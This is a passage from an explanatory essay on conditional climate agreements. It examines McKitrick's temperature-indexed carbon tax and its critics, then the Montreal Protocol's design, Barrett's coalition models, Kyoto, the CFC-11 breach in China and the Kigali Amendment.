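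He cites projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, that imply warming of 0.2°C to 1.2°C per decade in this region. The tax would then rise by $4 to $24 a decade. Over the previous decade the satellites had shown a rise of only about 0.08°C, which would add $1.60. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for thirty years:

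| Warming per decade | Rise in tax per decade | Tax after 30 years | Plant's total tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08°C | $1.60 | $9.50 | $213 million |
| 0.2°C | $4 | $16.70 | $321 million |
| 1.2°C | $24 | $76.70 | $1,221 million |

The tax would pass $200 by 2100 at the top of the range, as McKitrick says, but would reach only about $42 at the bottom.

### The rate on recent data

UAH readings for the tropics averaged 0.29°C from June to November 2025 (Spencer, 2026) and 0.20°C from December to May (Spencer, 2026, in a later post). The twelve-month average was 0.244°C, which comes to about $4.90 at $20 per degree.

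But these anomalies use a newer and warmer base period, 1991 to 2020. The midpoints of the two periods are 17 years apart, and UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives a global trend of 0.16°C per decade. If the tropics warmed at about the same rate, the old base period was about 0.27°C cooler. Adding that difference gives an anomaly of about 0.52°C and a tax of roughly $10.

A tax based on UAH's readings alone would have been $3.60 in 2007, so the rate has risen by about $3.50 a decade. That is more than twice the pace McKitrick offered the sceptics and slightly below the bottom of the range he took from the IPCC. The comparison is rough, because UAH has since revised its series and the recent figure covers one year instead of three. A three-year average would be higher because it would include January and February 2024. Spencer's *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2025*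 (2025) lists tropical readings of 1.20°C and 1.17°C for those months.

### Why a thermometer might find the right tax

Economists usually want a carbon tax to equal the harm that one more tonne of emissions will do, but nobody knows that figure. In *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011), McKitrick objects to two common ways of estimating it. Models that compute the best path for the tax in advance assume away much of the uncertainty. In models where governments learn from the effects of their policies, finding the right policy takes a discouragingly long time. He claims that a rule based on observed temperature closely approximates the taxes a fully informed government would have set.

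A simplified case shows why this might work. Suppose yearly damage grows with the square of the warming, T, so that it equals b × T², and each extra tonne raises the temperature by a tiny amount, s. The extra damage each year from one more tonne is then about

2 × b × s × T

The harm is proportional to the temperature, so a tax that follows the temperature rises in step with the harm, and nobody has to forecast the temperature to set the tax.

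The multiplier still has to be right, and it depends on b and s, the quantities in dispute. If s is twice as large as the government assumed, the same past emissions will have produced twice the warming. A tax with a fixed multiplier doubles, but the harm from another tonne quadruples because both s and T have doubled, so the tax rises too little. Temperature readings also don't measure b, the damage that warming does. When Climate Audit's *The T3 Tax* (2007) introduced the proposal, a sympathetic reader asked whether 20 was the correct multiplier to start with.

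### A majority with opposite forecasts

In *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (2017), McKitrick and his colleague Jamie Lee ask whether voters would support such a tax. They model people who hold different beliefs about future warming and decide by majority vote, and they compare a vote on a static tax with a vote on one that adjusts to new information in a second period. Each voter predicts the adjustable tax from his or her own beliefs, and so expects it to move roughly as he or she would wish. Wider disagreement undermines support for the static tax, but the adjustable one wins a majority however far apart the voters' beliefs are. This result also holds to some extent when voters strategically misrepresent their beliefs.

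Suppose five voters' forecasts of warming lead them to want future carbon taxes of $20, $25, $30, $35 and $40, and someone proposes a fixed tax of $30. Each wants a figure closer to $30 than to zero, so all five prefer the proposal to no tax. Now suppose they want $2, $5, $10, $53 and $80. The average is still $30, but the first three voters would rather have no tax, so the proposal fails. If the tax will instead follow the measured temperature, each voter expects it to reach the figure they want, and all five can vote for it.

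A carbon tax tied to measured temperature can work when voters disagree only about how much temperatures will rise. Someone who thinks each degree of warming will do ten times as much harm as the formula assumes will find the tax too low even if her temperature forecast is right. Others oppose any carbon tax. When Robert Murphy, an economist at the Institute for Energy Research, named Robert Bradley as a sceptic who would need a low starting rate, Bradley replied on the blog MasterResource that "a penny per ton is too high".

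McKitrick also makes it a condition that the tax replace other carbon regulations, such as efficiency standards and renewable energy programmes, and says that otherwise it would probably do more harm than good. People who fear warming would therefore give up existing rules at once in return for a tax that might rise later. Like A in the opening bargain, they would act first and depend on the other side to do its part later.

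### Lag and noise

Carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere over many years, so a tax based on today's temperature reflects past emissions. One of McKitrick's two replies is that climate models predict earlier and stronger warming in the tropical troposphere than at the surface, which makes the tropospheric temperature a leading indicator. But it leads only the surface temperature and still lags behind emissions.

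His other reply is that investors look ahead. A company planning a pulp mill cares about the tax over the decades the mill will run. In the table, the plant's owner would owe over $1.2 billion if warming were fast and $213 million if it were slow, so the owner has good reason to study the forecasts. This reply is convincing for new plants whose owners expect warming. It hardly applies to sceptical owners, who will build as before, or to drivers, who pay today's rate for today's fuel.

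A futures market could spread the forecasts of people who expect warming. McKitrick and Elmira Aliakbari suggest that the government auction certificates that each exempt one tonne of emissions from the tax in a particular future year. If certificates for 2040 sold for the equivalent of $30 in that year, the price would imply a forecast temperature anomaly of 1.5°C. They find that this forecast would be unbiased, but that it would be certain to use all available information only if there were a strong scientific consensus. A proposal on Econlib would tie the tax itself to the futures price, so that the tax could rise before the warming arrived.

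The price would also reflect politics. If traders thought there was an even chance that a legislature would abolish the tax before 2040, a certificate that would otherwise sell for $30 would sell for about $15, and anyone using the price to forecast warming would predict half as much as traders expected.

Temperatures also swing from year to year for natural reasons. El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, heats the air after two to four months, according to Hindustan Times' *2026 is now closing in on becoming the warmest year on record* (2026). The tropical anomaly was 1.20°C in January 2024 and 0.03°C in February 2026. A tax based on that anomaly in single months would have dropped from $24 to 60 cents, about as much as a decade of warming at the fastest rate McKitrick cites would raise it. The Straits Times' *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C*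 (2026) reports, from preliminary data, that another strong El Niño helped make November 2026 the first month on record with surface temperatures more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The T3 rate would probably rise as that heat entered the average, and part of the increase would not be caused by carbon dioxide.

McKitrick answers that averaging over 12 to 36 months would remove most of this variation, and that companies already cope with changing energy prices. He adds that if warming does harm, a tonne emitted during a natural temperature spike does more harm, which is some reason for the tax to respond to the spike. But averaging makes the lag worse, because a three-year average reflects conditions that are on average eighteen months old.

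Murphy thinks natural swings in temperature make the bargain difficult. People who fear catastrophe will accept a low start only if the tax jumps at the first real evidence of warming, but the sharper the jump, the more damage a natural temperature spike can do if the sceptics are right. If natural cooling hides the warming for five years, the tax stays too low throughout. McKitrick replies that if the IPCC is right and people know it, they will plan for higher taxes, and if they don't know it, nobody can make the right choice anyway. His second point is too hasty, since people can act on a probability before they are certain.

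### Starting high

Murphy's sharpest objection concerns the starting rate. In *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (2010), he points out that the tax could just as well start at $100 a tonne and be cut whenever warming fell short of the models' forecasts. Sceptics who trusted their own forecasts should then expect the tax to fall. He doubts they would sign, so he does not think the other side's refusal of a tax that starts low shows that they doubt their own forecasts. Murphy was not recommending the $100 tax, and Murphy, Michaels and Knappenberger (2016) later argued against carbon taxes in general, including those that replace other taxes.

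A tax that starts low and one that starts high use the same evidence and could eventually reach the same rate, but they put the burden of waiting on different sides. If the tax starts low, people who fear warming accept years of cheap emissions. If it starts high, sceptics accept years of a tax they consider pointless.

In the simplest economic model, the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the harm. A $5 tax when the harm is $100 therefore wastes as much as a $100 tax when the harm is $5. If each figure were equally likely to be right, starting with a tax halfway between them, at $52.50, would halve the expected loss while the parties wait for evidence. Murphy says the best policy in theory is a tax equal to the best current estimate of the harm, updated as evidence arrives. But he also recognizes that nobody has agreed on this policy because the two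 sides have no common estimate.

McKitrick defends the low starting tax by arguing that most published estimates of the damage were low in 2007 and that governments are unlikely to agree on a large tax. He also notes that any climate policy implies some initial price for carbon. These are reasons to think a low tax is feasible, and perhaps correct, but they don't make it neutral between the two sides. He told Murphy that he considered his proposal close to doing nothing, because he expected the tax to start low and "gradually taper off from there".

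### Choosing and controlling the thermometer

McKitrick chose the tropical troposphere because, he says, models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it strongly and that the sun and other influences will not produce the same pattern. El Niño also moves this temperature a great deal, as the swings in the tropical readings show. The choice favoured sceptics too. As he noted in the same essay, satellites had recorded less warming in this layer than the models predicted, so a sceptic could expect a low tax from this index even if the surface, where people live, kept warming.

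The two teams whose figures he wanted to average did not agree either. In 2007 the figure from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) alone would have produced a tax of $5.80, about 60% more than UAH's. RSS also publishes several tropospheric series that weight altitudes differently, so a law would have to specify which one to use. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, noted in a reply to critics of carbon taxes that different analyses of the same satellite data gave different results.

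Routine technical decisions would change the tax. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2021) uses the new 1991–2020 base period and mentions that the agency supplying the data had changed its calibration equations at least twice. On the figures above, the change of base period alone would have cut the tax by more than $5, or about half. A law could fix the base period, but nobody can settle in advance how future satellites will be calibrated.

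Control of the measurement is also awkward because governments would both collect the tax and fund much of the science behind it. The UAH team says federal and state grants and contracts fund its climate research, and NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, archives the RSS series. Some readers of MasterResource feared that officials would adjust the temperature record upward to raise revenue. A government that wanted to avoid an unpopular tax increase would have a motive to adjust the record downward.

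The best protection is that several groups analyse the same satellite readings independently. If the formula used the median of four or five series, no single team could change the tax much. With an average of two, a revision of 0.1°C by either team changes the tax by $1. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that none of the existing series was good enough for this purpose. McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the data before they impose any climate policy, but people who think the danger is urgent would face another delay.

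### Holding later legislatures to the schedule

A legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. Murphy expects Congress to keep the tax high when temperatures fall because it will depend on the money by then, just as tariffs to protect new industries tend to outlive their purpose. McKitrick calls this irrelevant, since governments may also refuse to relax any other climate policy. That is a fair defence of the tax against other policies, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who agreed to the tax only because the rate was supposed to fall if he was right.

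The opposite failure seems at least as likely. Suppose the five voters adopt the tax and warming raises it to $53. Three of them had expected to pay $10 or less. Unless the warming has changed their minds, they have a reason to abolish the tax and the votes to do it.

British Columbia's experience suggests that a carbon tax with scheduled increases can survive for a while. The Canadian province introduced a tax of C$10 a tonne in 2008, raised it by C$5 a year until it reached C$30 in 2012, and returned the revenue through cuts to other taxes. *The Political Economy of British Columbia's Carbon Tax* describes how the tax survived a political backlash. Voters knew the size of each increase in advance, which they could not know under McKitrick's formula. The province nevertheless abolished the tax for consumers in 2025.

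The certificates could serve as a commitment device. A company that had bought exemptions for 2040 would have reason to defend the tax, because repeal would make them worthless. The government could also make repeal expensive by promising refunds to certificate holders if it happened. But companies without certificates would still gain from repeal, and the certificates would protect the tax only if enough people had bought them before the rate became burdensome.

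### When the trigger follows the damage

A's warning sign appeared early enough for B to stop, but temperature rises only after the emissions that cause the rise are in the air. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of harm and the tax climbs steadily from $5 to $50 over twenty years. Emitters underpay by an average of $22.50 a tonne during the climb, and charging the correct tax in the twenty-first year does nothing about the carbon dioxide they have already released.

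Emitters could pay a deposit of $50 a tonne at once and get most of it back, with interest, if the warming did not come. If it did come, the public would keep the money as compensation for the damage. But a company sure of its refund would hardly cut its emissions, so the deposit would do little to prevent that damage. To prevent it, the price has to make companies cut emissions before the evidence is complete, and the sceptics object to that.

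A carbon tax can respond earlier if it is tied to emissions, which officials can measure long before their effect on the climate. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes taxes that change automatically when a country misses its emissions targets, and several bills in the US Congress have included such mechanisms. AI companies similarly try to put the trigger before the harm when they make pledges that depend on a model's capabilities. But an emissions target requires the parties to agree how far to cut emissions, an argument the T3 tax was meant to spare them. Aldy (2019), in *Carbon Tax Review and Updating*, proposes that the United States instead review its tax periodically, using new evidence about the climate, the economy and other countries' efforts. Reviewers can act on a forecast, but both sides have to trust them to interpret the evidence.

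Metcalf (2021) counted 30 jurisdictions with carbon taxes in 2020. No government is known to have tied its rate to the temperature.

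## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

In the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, governments that disagreed about the ozone layer promised to halve their use of the suspected chemicals first and revise the cuts as evidence came in. McKitrick's tax would have worked in the opposite order, staying low until temperature measurements settled the disagreement.

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere and absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Industry used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. No model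 had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists were still arguing about its cause when delegates met in Montreal.

### What each side believed and wanted

The American government had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, at little cost because consumers were turning away from them. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy the ban, which would have protected Americans further at almost no extra expense.

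It also had a legal reason to want a treaty. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to regulate them. When the Reagan administration did not act, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that committed the agency to a decision on domestic production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, officials knew that without a treaty only American companies would be barred from using CFCs.

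The EPA wanted strict controls, while the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical, and some officials thought a freeze was enough. A senior participant credited a study by the Council of Economic Advisers with ending the dispute, because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The study may explain why the sceptics failed to reverse the American position, but not why the United States had proposed a 95% cut.

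DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had made its own conditional promise. It said in a 1975 newspaper advertisement that it was prepared to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. That summer, according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace critique of the company, its chairman told a trade magazine that the theory was "a science fiction tale". Like B in the opening bargain, DuPont expected to give up little by making the promise because it thought the condition was unlikely to be met. The condition was also much less binding than one tied to a sign in a public bulletin, because DuPont would decide for itself which evidence was reputable.

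Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstruct what happened next with help from company officials. In 1986 two DuPont scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company endorsed a worldwide limit, though it still saw no imminent danger at current emission levels and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

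DuPont said it had simply followed the science, and one executive told Congress that nobody that week had discussed the financial effects. Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered too. The main CFCs earned little, because the spray ban had left American producers with spare capacity and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them, but customers would not switch while the old chemicals were available. DuPont also expected strict domestic rules and preferred a treaty that would bind its rivals too.

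The European Community speculated that American producers had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs. DuPont had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but stopped funding the research because they were toxic or too expensive to sell. It had a head start, but there is no sign of a secret breakthrough. Others have suggested that DuPont acted because its CFC patents were expiring. Its officials denied this, and the timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates their expiry to the 1940s.

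The European producers had their own interests to protect. American manufacturers had lost about 20% of the world market because of the American spray ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. Britain, home to the large producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), earned considerable foreign exchange from exporting them. European leaders called the science speculative and accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". It is hard to tell how much of this they believed, because a government that doubted the danger and one that was protecting ICI would have said much the same.

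Developing countries mainly disputed who should pay. India and China pointed out that nations with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of the CFCs. Consumption in India and China was low but rising, and they did not want to forgo cheap refrigeration to solve a problem others had created. Sunstein adds that skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, so some of these countries may also have expected less benefit.

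The Protocol was therefore closest to the kind of agreement in which the parties accept duties for different reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

### The American calculation

Sunstein compares American estimates for the Montreal Protocol with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The Montreal figures come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures draw on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars. All are in billions:

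| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal cuts, all parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts, US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto cuts, all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts, US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On the Montreal figures, an official who thought the EPA's account of the danger had only a 1% chance of being right, and expected no benefit otherwise, would still have expected the treaty to yield about $36 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. The treaty would have broken even if that chance were about 0.6%. People in Washington could therefore disagree enormously about the risk and still accept the same treaty, as long as they roughly agreed on the cost. By contrast, a supporter of the Kyoto Protocol would have had to believe its benefits were 27 times the estimate to expect the United States to break even.

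The second row matters for compliance because if the United States would gain from cutting emissions on its own, it had little reason to cheat even if others did. It still wanted other countries to make cuts, because their emissions were growing. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the treaty.

These estimates deserve some caution. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and its low discount rate gave them a large present value. A 1997 Canadian study, which covered the whole world but only until 2060, estimated that 333,500 deaths would be avoided. It still put the benefits well above the cost of $235 billion. Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, and claims only that officials at the time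 believed it was a bargain.

### Terms that helped countries sign

The 1987 treaty froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20% starting in 1993 and 50% starting in 1998. It also imposed a freeze on three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, starting in 1992. The 50% cut was a compromise between the American proposal and the European Community's offer of a freeze. The gradual schedule made countries more willing to join, because companies had time to develop substitutes and customers could keep their existing equipment. Each country could also choose which CFCs to cut first, since the limits applied to a total weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone.

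Expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, after which the parties could tighten or relax the schedule of cuts. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals could bind everyone. The option to revise the schedule made the agreement easier to sign for both sides of the scientific dispute. Governments that expected the evidence to weaken could hope for looser limits later, and those that expected it to strengthen could accept a 50% cut for the time being.

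The protocol let developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts for ten years and increase their use in the meantime. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Sunstein puts the initial sum at $400 million; other accounts give $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

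The delay and the fund both encouraged developing countries to join. The fund also helped with compliance because it pays for particular projects over time, so a country that stops converting its factories can lose later payments. Developing countries had also wanted guaranteed access to the new technology. Industrial countries refused mandatory licensing, a kind of demand that had helped lead the United States to reject the seabed treaty. The London text instead included a promise to "facilitate" access, without specifying how.

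### Terms that made leaving costly

The Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force, and later restrictions covered exports and products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs but would lose many customers. These restrictions gave outsiders a reason to join and members a reason to stay. A party could withdraw with a year's notice after four years under the limits, but it would then face the same restrictions.

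The parties dealt with ordinary breaches by members mainly through reports, advice and pressure. Each government reported its own production and trade, and no party could send inspectors into a rival's factories. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to allow such inspections for missiles three months after the protocol was signed.

Most of the sceptics soon changed their minds, so the treaty did not have to hold them to their word for long. Shortly after the signing, scientists published aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine, and the panel's report followed in March 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force. ICI came to see a commercial opportunity in substitutes. The European Community then pressed for a complete phase-out, and in London the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward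 to 1996. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by CEI, an American free-market group, still argued more than ten years after the signing that the threat had been much less serious than claimed and the costs substantial. By then, hardly any government that had to make the cuts agreed.

The treaty's supporters disagreed over what should replace CFCs. DuPont had planned to replace up to 40% of CFC demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of these too, and in 1990 Congress limited them. DuPont argued that the threat of regulation would discourage investment in the substitutes that made a phase-out possible. The electronics industry further upset DuPont's plans by switching to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new DuPont solvent. The company still complied, but it could no longer expect the treaty it had supported to create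 as large a market for its substitutes.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would keep an environmental treaty if no court could force them to. He looked for a stable coalition, one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

Suppose each of ten identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5 to itself, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would lose 2.5, so none cuts alone. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a country that leaves this group while the others keep cutting saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own cut, so its gain rises to 9.

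As countries leave, the remaining members gain less from cutting. The stable coalition has four members, each of which gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing to cut, so they would stop too, and the country that left would gain nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join the four, because it gains 4 from outside and would gain only 1.5 as a fifth member.

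In general, if a cut costs c and gives each country b, the stable coalition is the smallest whole number of members k for which

k × b ≥ c

The ten countries gain a total of 26 from this treaty, compared with 65 if all of them cut. If b rises from 1 to 2, cooperation becomes more valuable, but the stable coalition shrinks to two, because two members are then enough to make cutting worthwhile for both. Members stay only if the treaty would collapse without them, so a stable coalition has no members to spare.

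Unlike the countries in Barrett's model, the United States would have gained by cutting CFC emissions even if no other country did, according to the EPA's estimates. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many nations had reduced their emissions before the treaty took effect and by more than it required. Sunstein notes that governments may have made some of these early cuts because they expected the treaty. Barrett's model better describes the countries that were less sure they would gain.

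### How trade restrictions change the result

Barrett later added trade to his analysis. Suppose each pair of countries gives both partners a gain of 0.5 from trading with each other, and members of the treaty stop trading with outsiders. The table shows what one country gains by joining or staying out, compared with having no treaty and full trade:

| Other countries already in | Stay out, normal trade | Join, normal trade | Stay out, restricted trade | Join, restricted trade |
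|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

If members trade normally with non-members, a country is always better off staying out. If members restrict that trade, a country should join when eight others have, and once all ten countries are members, none gains by leaving. But restrictions would hurt the members of a small coalition, who would lose most of their trade partners. A treaty of this kind therefore needs enough members before the restrictions begin.

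The Montreal Protocol had such a condition. It could enter into force only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a rule that the treaty starts only once it has eight members would give each of the eight 3.5 and bring in the remaining two.

The trade restrictions must also be credible. If one of the ten leaves, each of the other nine loses 0.5 by refusing to trade with it, so they may prefer to keep trading. With CFCs, members had a reason to restrict trade, because production might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. DuPont warned of this and wanted participation to be as broad as possible.

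Nearly every country eventually joined, so the parties hardly had to use the trade restrictions. Countries may have joined because the threat of restrictions worked, or because the fund was generous. China and India stayed out after the parties agreed the trade rules in 1987, and joined only after they agreed to create the fund in 1990. The prospect of lost trade seems not to have been enough by itself to persuade those two countries, at least.

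### Uncertainty that everyone shares

Several economists have asked whether countries agree more easily before they know who will gain. Seong-Lin Na and Hyun Song Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, showed in a three-country model that they can. To take an invented example, suppose a treaty costs each country 5 and will give two of them 8 and the third 2, but nobody knows which country will get 2. Each expects an average benefit of 6, so all three sign. If they find out before signing, the third country knows it would lose 3 and refuses to sign unless the others compensate it.

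This result covers only the decision to sign. If the three countries sign without knowing the answer and later learn it, the unlucky country has a reason to leave, and the other two need some way to bind it to the agreement or pay it to stay.

Charles Kolstad (2007) found that uncertainty about a benefit that is the same for everyone tends to make the stable coalition smaller, while the prospect of learning more can make it larger or smaller depending on the numbers. Learning can also reduce the total gain, as in Barrett's example, where each cut is equally likely to give every country 0.6 or 1.4. If countries know only the average, 1, four of them join and the total expected gain is 26. If they learn the figure before deciding, six join when it is 0.6 and three when it is 1.4. Average membership rises to 4.5, but the average total gain falls to about 23, because the coalition is smallest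 when cutting is most useful.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested another form of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each student ten chips that cost €0.10 to contribute and ten that cost €1. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before deciding how many chips to contribute, but the pledges weren't binding.

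When everyone knew the threshold was 150, a student who held back one expensive chip that the group needed to reach it saved €0.95 and lost €15. Most groups reached the threshold. They also did well when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each extra chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who paid €1 for it but €1.50 to the group as a whole. The ten students would therefore have done best if they had all contributed everything, but cooperation collapsed and they contributed far less.

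A narrower range changes the incentives. When it spans ten chips, one more chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the contributor alone. By this arithmetic, cooperation should hold if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed sharply above and below such a cutoff. Better science can therefore help people cooperate if it locates a danger precisely enough, but a modest improvement may have no effect.

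### When beliefs differ

In all of these models and experiments, the players share the same uncertainty about whether a threshold exists and how close it is. McKitrick and Lee's voters do hold different beliefs, but their legislature can bind the minority, whereas governments negotiating a treaty cannot bind a country that refuses to join.

Barrett's example suggests why the Protocol's terms could work even so. Suppose one of the ten countries thinks the danger is a myth and that cuts bring no benefit. With normal trade, it expects to lose 3.5 by joining. If the other nine have joined and restrict their trade with it, it expects to lose 4.5 by staying out, so it joins. It only has to believe that the others will carry out their threat to restrict trade, even if it still thinks the danger is a myth.

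A fund can have the same effect. If four worried countries each expect to gain 1 from one more cut, they can together offer the sceptic anything from 3.5 to 4 to make it. Both instruments replace a disputed benefit with money or trade, which the sceptic values as everyone else does. They also encourage compliance, because the sceptic would lose the trade or the payments if it broke away later.

### Kyoto without these terms

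The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions. It set emission limits for industrial countries but none for developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol had only given developing countries more time to make their cuts. In 1997 the American Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The Clinton administration signed anyway but never sought ratification. George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

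Sunstein attributes much of the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols to their estimated costs and benefits for the United States. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They estimated that it would cost the United States between $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits and $852 billion without effective trading. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein's comparison underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much more governments must do about it. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that a handful of chemical companies could profit from replacing CFCs and that the cost was spread thinly among users, while the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries.

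Several countries that accepted Kyoto had agreed to little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but they had already fallen to 70% of that level. Sunstein expected many other countries to miss their targets. Spain was allowed a 15% rise from its 1990 level, but in 2003 its emissions were 42% above it. A later study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period met their obligations, nine of them through the treaty's trading mechanisms. Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew before the final accounting and faced no penalty.

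A treaty can have a high compliance rate even when some countries never join and others leave. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol and Canada withdrew from it, so neither counts as having violated it. Under the Montreal Protocol's rules, both would have faced trade restrictions.

### CFC-11 and the factories in China

Every country has ratified the Protocol. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, estimates that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

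The most serious known breach came to light in 2018. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements pointed to eastern Asia, and The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* says many clues led to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who said they were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

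In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

Countries could detect the increase without inspecting each other's factories, because everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere. But this mixing also made the source hard to identify. Scientists took about six years to notice and report the increase, and they could trace only part of it because few monitoring stations were downwind of the suspected regions. The case also shows that a government's promise doesn't guarantee that its companies will comply. China had accepted the ban and received money from the fund, but some of its manufacturers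 could still save money by breaking the ban.

### The Kigali Amendment and the state of the ozone layer

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap a lot of heat. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed on an amendment to reduce HFCs. Industrial countries began in 2019 and must cut them by 85% by 2036, while developing countries have later schedules and support from the fund. Restrictions on trade in HFCs with non-parties begin in 2033. Carbon News reports 164 ratifications and an estimate that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. In July 2026, ahead of a November meeting of the parties, delegates discussed how much money the fund will need for 2027 to 2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

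The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. The next assessment's executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

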